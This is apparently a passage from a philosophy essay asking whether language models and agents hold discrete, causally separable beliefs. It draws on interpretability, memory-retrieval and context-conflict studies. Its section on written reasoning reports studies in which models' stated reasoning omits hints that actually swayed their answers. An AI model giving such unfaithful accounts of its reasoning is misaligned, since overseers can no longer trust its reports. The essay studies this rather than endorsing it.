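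The condition on hidden units is easier to assess, because neurons with a meaning as clear as the Obama neuron's are unusual. Most are polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A concept can instead have its own direction, a particular combination of activations over many neurons, and researchers have found many directions with recognisable meanings, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Transformers therefore largely meet the condition as written, which concerns single units and small groups of them. But Ramsey and colleagues included it because they expected such networks to have no interpretable parts at all, and meaningful directions are the sort of hidden code that they admitted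 they could not rule out.

### Language models as models of human cognition

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) describes two roles that AI systems have had in cognitive science. Researchers have used them as models of how people think, and have also asked whether the systems themselves think. The two roles are connected, since on some theories of mind a system that perfectly replicated our cognitive processes would have those processes. But a system might have beliefs of its own while working quite differently from us. The 1990 conditional concerns only networks used as models of how people think.

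Few researchers offer language models as accounts of how people remember facts. The liveliest debate is about grammar. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) identifies three positions in that debate, one of which is also called eliminativism. Its supporters want language models to replace traditional theories of grammar because they think a sufficiently accurate simulation of what people say is a better explanation than those theories offer. Even if they were right about grammar, accurate simulation would not be enough for Ramsey and colleagues' argument, which depends on how memory stores information. Two systems can give the same answers while storing information differently.

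Klein (2025) argues in *What Do Language Models Model?* that transformers model a collection of text, not the human abilities that produced it. Human language, Klein argues, requires mental structures more complex than an ordered list, such as the branching structure of a sentence, while a transformer's vectors support a list at best. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that seems to count against this. After "The keys to the cabinet", models favour "are" over "is", which requires them to link the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer noun. Erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations impairs this ability. Klein can reply that a model may represent the structure of a sentence without itself using a structured format, just as a written list can describe a family tree. This reply is coherent, but it becomes less clear what models lack as they use such structure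 correctly in more ways.

The differences in learning are less controversial. Language models learn from text instead of speech, and from vastly more words than any child hears. Some researchers therefore train small models on amounts of language closer to a child's, to test particular ideas about how children learn grammar. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats large models as a second class of intelligent systems to compare with humans. If a feature of human cognition also appears in systems that developed under very different pressures, it may reflect a general principle of intelligence. This method requires evidence about both humans and models, so we can't infer that people store facts in a distributed way just because transformers do.

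Transformers therefore do not currently meet the third condition, and finding out how they store facts would not show whether people have beliefs. We can still ask whether the reasons Ramsey and colleagues gave would count against beliefs in the models themselves. The network need not be a theory of anything else for this question, because it is the system in question. It would still matter whether the network implements a symbolic program. Millière and Buckner report that a transformer trained to follow chains of assignments in simple computer programs learned to use its vectors as an addressable memory, but they consider it an open question whether such mechanisms amount to a classical system.

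### Many vectors at once

Ramsey and colleagues objected that activation patterns could not be beliefs because a network has only one pattern at a time. This was true of Network A but is false of transformers. If each of the eight words in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is one token, a model with 32 layers computes 256 vectors for the phrase, not counting the initial embeddings. The vectors at "Dallas" and "is" can encode different things, and later positions can draw on both. A single vector can also combine several meaningful directions, so a model can represent both Texas and the idea of a capital at the same position.

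This removes the objection about number but not the one about duration, because the vectors exist only while the model processes text. A transformer's standing beliefs, if it has any, would still have to be in its weights or in text it can consult.

Another consequence of having many vectors in many layers matters more for the Clouseau example. Unlike Network A, a transformer can go through intermediate steps even when it produces only one word, so it might retrieve one fact along the way and leave another unused.

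### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a step in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, they trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Most of these were inactive at any given moment, and many were easy to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that made the model more likely to say "Austin". Another, shorter path did not go through the Texas features.

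Because the second network is only an approximation, Lindsey and colleagues tested the result on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features hardly changed. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model then answered the Dallas question with "Sacramento".

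This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an intermediate representation of Texas. It also bears on individual efficacy. The model had stored the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, since it used that fact when the researchers activated the California features, but it apparently did not use the fact in the original run. So one stored fact seems to have contributed to the answer while another had no noticeable effect.

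A fact can be idle even while the weights that store it are in use, as in the four-weight memory. This is a reply to a holist who might object that the weights storing the fact about Sacramento were used in both runs, because the model multiplies by the same weights whatever the question is. In a real model the fact's contribution is probably not exactly zero, but it may be small enough to ignore.

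The experiment shows less about the stored facts. Lindsey and colleagues changed activations and left the weights alone, so they did not find out which weights store the fact about Austin or whether removing it would disturb other facts. By their own estimate, their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this case was one of the successes. They usually suppressed features by pushing them below zero, as Yona and colleagues did with neurons, and this could exaggerate some of the effects. That is less of a worry for the answer "Sacramento", because damaging the representation of Texas probably would not by itself produce the capital of the state they had substituted.

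Similar substitutions work in models that also process images. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers showed a model the Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division containing the country's capital. Its answer was "Ottawa, Ontario". When they replaced the parts of its internal state that represented the country, the answer became "Athens, Attica". This single change affected both the city and the region, and the two still matched.

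Some answers don't come from such an orderly chain. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the fact a model needs for a later step can become available before the one it needs for an earlier step. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites research in which models answering multi-step questions often used a shortcut that bypassed their knowledge neurons. Information can also be present without yet affecting the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) studied prompts requesting something about a given item, such as a fact about a country. Information about the item was available early, but it controlled the answer only in later layers, after information about what was being requested had done so. This difference between being available and controlling the answer resembles the difference between having a belief and using it, which the revised version of Clark's test requires.

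### When other components take over

A component can matter even if disabling it leaves the model's answer unchanged, because another component may take over. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small model, GPT-2, completes a sentence with the right person's name. They found "backup heads", attention heads that did the main heads' job only when the main heads were disrupted. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found the same kind of self-repair more generally and called it the hydra effect.

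The revised version of Clark's test deals with backup heads in the same way as the hospital's generator. The researcher can disable the main heads while keeping the backup heads at their activations from the normal run. This is hard to do in a brain but easy in a transformer, where a researcher can set any activation to any value. Compensation therefore makes careless experiments misleading, but it does not show that there is no fact about which component was responsible.

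Weakening one route also does not always strengthen another. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how a phrase that sets the time, such as a year, affects which fact a model recalls. The phrase can act through the vectors for the subject of the sentence or by a more direct route. When the researchers blocked the first route, their measure of the second rose by between 0.17 and 0.30. This rise was a side effect of the blocking, since it was just as large when they left out the signal whose effect they were measuring. After they corrected for this, the change in the direct route ranged from −0.045 to 0.010 across four models and was not clearly different from zero in any of them. The effects of the two routes seem to add together, as those of the train and hotel facts did when the probe overlapped with both keys.

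The alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found for about four-fifths of facts are harder to interpret. A model can use these layers when an experimenter forces it to, but the researchers do not know whether it does so in normal use or whether the layers are a leftover from training. If the model does normally use them, both sets might contribute to the same answer. If they are a leftover, the alternative set would be like a belief that a person has but never needs.

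All these backups are different ways of recalling or using the same fact, whereas Clouseau has two different facts, either of which would be enough for his conclusion. Of the experiments described here, the Dallas study comes closest to his case, because the direct association between Dallas and Austin could also have produced the answer. But that association is more like a habit than a second reason, and the tracing suggests it was active together with the two-step route.

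A closer test would use a question that a model could answer from either of two stored facts. For example, it could infer that whales are not fish from the fact that they are mammals or from the fact that they feed their young on milk. Researchers would first check which fact the model represented on the way to its answer. If it represented only the mammal fact, they would suppress that representation while keeping everything related to milk at its normal level. A changed answer would show that the model had reasoned from the mammal fact without using the other. If the model represented neither fact on the way, its answer might come directly from the weights, as Network A's do, and there might be nothing to determine which fact it had used.

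### What else belief might require

A clear result of this kind would show that a model can use one stored fact without using another, which is the main thing Ramsey and colleagues thought distributed networks could not do. Philosophers who ask whether language models have beliefs mostly look for other things.

Chalmers points out that finding a concept in a model is not the same as finding a proposition. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. The Texas features likewise represent a state, not the proposition that Austin is its capital. In the Dallas study, that proposition corresponds at best to the step from Texas and "capital" to "Austin". Chalmers would like researchers to build systems that log a model's propositional attitudes and, ideally, which earlier attitudes played a substantial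 role in producing each later one. Such a log would record individual efficacy. No current method can produce one, but in proposing it Chalmers assumes that there would often be individual efficacy to record.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations that affect what they do. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found activations that encoded the state of each square, and when they changed the activations for one square, the model's next moves fitted the altered board. The representation of a single square can therefore have its own effect on the model's moves, though it represents the current position in a game rather than a stored fact.

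Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have them. They think the most serious reason for doubt is that slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. This is close to the worry about projectable predicates. If a model asserts something in answer to one question and denies it in answer to a slightly different one, saying that it "believes" the claim tells us little about what it will do next. They consider the reply that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. But all these agents would share the same weights, so the weights could not hold the beliefs that distinguish them.

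The philosopher Grace Helton argues that believers must be able to revise their beliefs in light of strong evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, while its activations change in response to what it reads. If Helton is right, a model might have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones.

Millière and Buckner set out a standard under which an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be mistaken. This standard does not include discreteness. They report a stricter proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who require belief-like states to be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the states works across different subjects. It is also related to projectability, and the evidence for it is poor so far. Some methods of detecting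 whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, though the fault may be in the methods and not in the models.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, considers when the word "belief" is appropriate. A bare language model takes in a text and returns probabilities for the next token. Shanahan accepts that it encodes knowledge but thinks it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs, because we normally use the word for creatures that investigate the world and change their behavior in response to what they find. The word fits better as engineers add conversation, vision, tool use and control of a robot's body. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that already plan, write and test software over many steps, though users set their goals. If Shanahan is right, two systems could contain the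 same transformer, with the same facts stored in the same weights, and it could be appropriate to attribute beliefs to only one of them.

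## Written text as a store of beliefs in language models

Many systems built around language models keep information as sentences in text files. Anyone can find, read and delete one of these sentences, whereas a transformer's weights are hard to divide into single facts. If the sentences can be beliefs, these systems might satisfy propositional modularity however their weights store facts. That would not show that people have beliefs, since human memory does not work like a text file.

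### Three places for a sentence

The simplest written store of beliefs is the context window, the text a model uses to compute the next word. A user might write that the village hotel is closed and, ten messages later, ask where the butler could have slept. The model's weights have not changed. The program around the model sends it the whole conversation again, and attention moves information from the word "closed" to the position where the answer begins. If the program leaves out the early message, the model no longer has that information.

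Long projects outgrow the context window, so engineers also let systems keep notes in a file or database. After each session, a model writes down what seems worth keeping. When a new question arrives, a search program scores the notes for relevance and copies the highest-scoring ones into the context window, where the model reads them like any other text.

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The program adds each token the model produces to the input for the next, so a sentence such as "the morning train was out of service" can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Written reasoning therefore resembles occurrent belief, while notes in a file resemble standing beliefs. Text in the context window lasts as long as the conversation does.

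We can read the meanings of sentences in all three places without decoding. But we can't tell from a sentence's presence what attitude the system has to it. As Chalmers points out, a system could represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. "The hotel is closed" might be in the context window because the user believes it, or because it comes from a novel that the user wants edited.

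We can also delete one sentence from any of these places without changing the others. The model's activations are less separate, because the vector at each position depends on the text before it. Deleting the first sentence of a prompt can therefore change the vectors for every later sentence.

### The hotel and the train in a notes file

Imagine an agent that is investigating the butler and has two notes in its file: "The hotel is closed" and "The train is cancelled". Search programs commonly turn each note into a vector and compare it with a vector for the question. We can reuse the keys from the four-weight memory, (0.6, 0.8) for the train and (0.8, −0.6) for the hotel, and let the question have the vector (0.96, 0.28). If the search returns only the best match, its log might look like this:

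| Note | Score | Copied into the context window |
|---|---|---|
| The train is cancelled | 0.8 | yes |
| The hotel is closed | 0.6 | no |

The four-weight memory responded to the same vector with a mixture of both facts. Here, by contrast, the hotel note has no effect, because the model would have received the same input without it. If the agent concludes that the butler is lying, we can say that it used the train note and not the hotel note.

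Deleting the train note leaves the hotel note in place. The search then returns the hotel note, and the agent may reach the same conclusion. Clark's original test would therefore miss the train note's role, as it did with Clouseau. We can easily carry out the revised test by deleting the train note and also stopping the search from returning the hotel note, which it did not return the first time.

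The log is less helpful if the search returns the best two notes. Suppose the model then gives these probabilities to the answer that the butler is lying:

| Notes in the context window | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Train only | 0.88 |
| Hotel only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Deleting either note alone lowers the probability by at most 0.03, but deleting both lowers it by 0.70. The model may have relied on the train note, the hotel note or both, and the log would be the same in each case. To find out, a researcher would have to examine the model's activations, as in the Dallas study. A researcher can tell from the log which note had an effect only when the search has already selected only one of them.

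Deleting or correcting a stored item can also leave items derived from it out of date. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) deals with this problem in agents that derive items such as reusable procedures from what they have stored. If our agent has already noted that the butler is lying, that note will survive the deletion of the train note. This is a practical problem for engineers, but it hardly counts against discreteness, since people also keep conclusions after forgetting the evidence for them. A summary that combines the hotel and the train in one sentence is more awkward for discreteness, because removing only one of the two facts would require rewriting the sentence.

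### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that most leading theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. A language agent combines a language model with written records of its observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville.

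Each Smallville agent starts with a short text about its occupation, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program adds the agent's observations to a "memory stream" in English. The language model rates the memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent's initial text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like.

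This agent can easily count as a believer on theories that identify belief with patterns of behaviour. Jerry Fodor's theory also places requirements on the believer's inner states. Fodor held that a psychology posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent believes p if its memory stream contains a sentence with that content, and desires p if the stream contains "You desire that p". These sentences have meanings, they affect what the agent does, and we can use them to reason about its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of such agents that "their language of thought is English".

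The argument has an advantage over attempts to find beliefs in a language model alone. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that, even on a view like Fodor's, beliefs generally cannot be separated from desires. It is unclear what a language model desires on its own, but a Smallville agent's desires are written down.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sentences obey the generalisations of common sense. A navigation system may store "the bridge is closed" and choose another route, but few people would say that it believes anything about the bridge. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) holds that stored sentences count as an agent's beliefs or desires because of the roles its architecture gives them. The model must therefore use the sentences roughly as people use beliefs, and it is not enough that the programmers intended it to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that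 functionalists who define belief by the best scientific theory of human cognition may disagree with them, because language agents work so differently from humans.

### A distributed reader for discrete sentences

A sentence in a file has no effect until a transformer processes it, and the transformer's information about hotels and trains is in its weights. A critic could therefore say that the sentence is only a stimulus, like a road sign, and that the agent's belief, if it has one, is the network's response to the sentence.

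Any theory on which beliefs are stored sentences needs something to read those sentences. Circuits do this in a conventional computer, and nobody concludes that the stored sentences play no causal role. The 1990 argument also depends on propositions being stored in a distributed way. A notes file does not store them that way, so the argument does not apply to the file, even if it applies to the network that reads it.

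This reply covers only what the agent has written down. To conclude from "The train is cancelled" that the butler is lying, the agent must also know that cancelled trains carry no passengers and that people usually remember how they travelled that morning. Neither fact is in its notes. An engineer could add them, but the model would still need unwritten knowledge to apply them, as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. A file can give an agent some separately stored beliefs, but much of what it relies on will remain in the weights.

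### Notes that a model retrieves but does not use

A search can copy a note into the context window without the model using it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents tasks that required a fact from an earlier session, such as the refund a customer had agreed to. Agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks. In the easiest version, agents with memory succeeded 55 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of memory, so the stored text affected what they did.

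In the hardest version, the fact changed between sessions and the agent needed the latest value. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had that value in its retrieved notes in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30. The true number may be higher, because the automatic check missed some values that an agent used in a different format. The search also tended to return old and new values together without marking which was newer. When an agent acted on the old address instead of the new one, one note affected its action and a competing note did not, which is consistent with individual efficacy. Agents whose memory replaced old facts with new ones succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of these tasks, compared with 35 to 70 per cent for agents that searched through everything.

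*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much influence single propositions within longer notes had on a model's response. Its 1,500 test cases specified whether each proposition should have no influence, give limited support, or control an important conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, but it gave every proposition the right influence in only 28.4 per cent of its responses. It gave at least one proposition too much influence in 53.3 per cent and at least one too little in 35.8 per cent.

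Language models set the correct levels, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Cao and colleagues also tested the models without letting them reason first. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a stored sentence reliably has the effects we would expect of a belief with the same content. They don't suggest that single propositions lack separate effects, because the study measures how much influence each proposition had. Its automatic judge agreed with a human on 96.7 per cent of a sample of 150 judgments.

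*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares an agent's runs with and without its memory to try to trace its behaviour to a particular note. Evidence that the agent followed a note includes a reference to the note in its reasoning, or actions that follow the note's instructions and differ from those in the run without memory. In one example, an agent follows a note that recommends waiting for a temperature to level off, while a more suitable note, which says to stop as soon as the thermometer passes a threshold, stays idle.

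*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measures how useful memories are by how much having them changes the agent's score. This test is close to Clark's original one and has the same weakness.

### When text and weights disagree

A note may also conflict with information stored in the weights. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, many about films and books, and gave them a sentence with a false answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models followed the false sentence. The last column is from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

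| Model | Given only the sentence and the question | After first giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

(DeepSeek's middle figure is low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.)

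The models often had no correct answer for the false sentence to override. Without it, Claude answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62 per cent. In another version, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence, and Claude still followed the sentence for 93 per cent of the questions it had originally got right. Text in the prompt can therefore override correct information in the weights. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known, for 72 per cent of the best-known subjects compared with 95 per cent of the most obscure.

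The effect of the instruction matters more to whether the models believe the sentence. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all of them followed the false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge, three of them rarely did. A person can answer questions about a novel without believing what happens in it. A model that follows a sentence may likewise only be reporting what the text contains, so these experiments show that the sentence affects the model's answers but not that the model believes it.

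Irrelevant changes can also affect whether a model's answer follows the text or its weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but rewording the question could change how often a single model did so by as much as 95 percentage points. For one small model, Pythia 2.8B, inserting a passage about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29 to 93 per cent. We would not expect a belief about Poland to gain or lose influence because of such changes. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more stable.

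The weights also affect how well a model reasons about a text. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, and asked nine models the corresponding questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy was 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower for the invented versions. Only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the wrong answers repeated the real fact, so the models rarely replaced the text's information with a memorised answer. They reasoned better about familiar subjects, and that advantage is hard to attribute to one stored belief that competes with the text.

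### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

A language model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer, even when it appears to show which fact the model used, as in "The train was cancelled, so the butler is lying". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a path that runs from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer from a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning. A model that takes the shortcut can still write plausible reasoning.

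In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, hints influenced the answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user 53.9 per cent of the time. The rates depend on the scoring, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points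 apart.

An omission of this kind shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but not that it has no effect on the answer. The hint may have changed what the model wrote, and the writing may then have led to the answer. Researchers have to change the writing to test whether it has an effect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct step-by-step answers, introduced an error into one step, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer.

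| Task | Followed the error |
|---|---|
| Easier maths problems | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 40.9% |

The figure for hard reasoning may be too high. In a random sample of those problems, the rate was 24 per cent according to two human annotators and 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. But when Jia and Mu changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, which are easy to score, the model followed the error 64.5 per cent of the time. A smaller model trained specifically for reasoning followed fewer errors, at most 16.8 per cent on any of the three sets of tasks.

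On the easier maths problems, Gemma usually continued with the correct reasoning and did not mention the error. The model might normally use the written step and recalculate from the question only when the step is wrong, so these results don't show that the original, correct step had no effect on the answer. The results for hard problems are more informative, because changing one written step often changed the answer. Individual written steps can therefore have separate effects, at least in models of this size, but we can't assume that every step a model writes helped cause its answer. People's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong too, and common sense allows that the reason Clouseau gives may differ from the one he acted on.

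### Whether the beliefs belong to the model

Written notes restore discreteness for the facts they contain, but they only partly restore causal separability. A search can leave one note out of the model's input, which prevents that note from affecting the output. When two notes are in the same input, however, separating their causal roles can be as difficult as it is for two facts stored in the same weights. Who or what would have the beliefs is a separate question.

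In Smallville, one language model does the reasoning for all the residents, but each resident has its own memory stream. If one stream contains "The hotel is closed" and another contains "The hotel is open", it would be odd to say that the model believes both. If we replaced the model and kept the stream, the agent would still have its record of the hotel. The entries in a stream are therefore better candidates for beliefs of the whole agent (the model, the stream and the program that connects them) than of the model alone.

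The same is true of written reasoning. The bare language model that Shanahan describes could not write out any reasoning without a surrounding program to choose each token and run the model again.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool such as a diary can be part of a mind, which is one reply to the objection that a language agent's file is only a tool. They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook, carries it everywhere and trusts it without question. In their view, he believes that a museum is on a certain street even before he looks up the address. An agent's file is similar in some ways, since the program consults it automatically and the agent may have no other lasting record of its past. But unlike the man, who trusts his notebook, the agents in Mishra and Mishra's hardest tasks often failed to act on the correct note.

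Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose a condition, similar to Egan's autonomy condition, that could exclude some agents. A marionette has no beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about its behaviour explain that behaviour. For the same reason, they deny beliefs to characters in a novel whose author works out what each character would do. A language model that writes a plan for a Smallville resident is similar to such an author. If the model had its own beliefs about what the resident would do, the resident might, like the marionette, have no beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model outside an agent has stable enough desires to count as an agent, which helps them avoid this result. But evidence of beliefs and desires in the model itself could then weaken their case for beliefs in the agents built around it.
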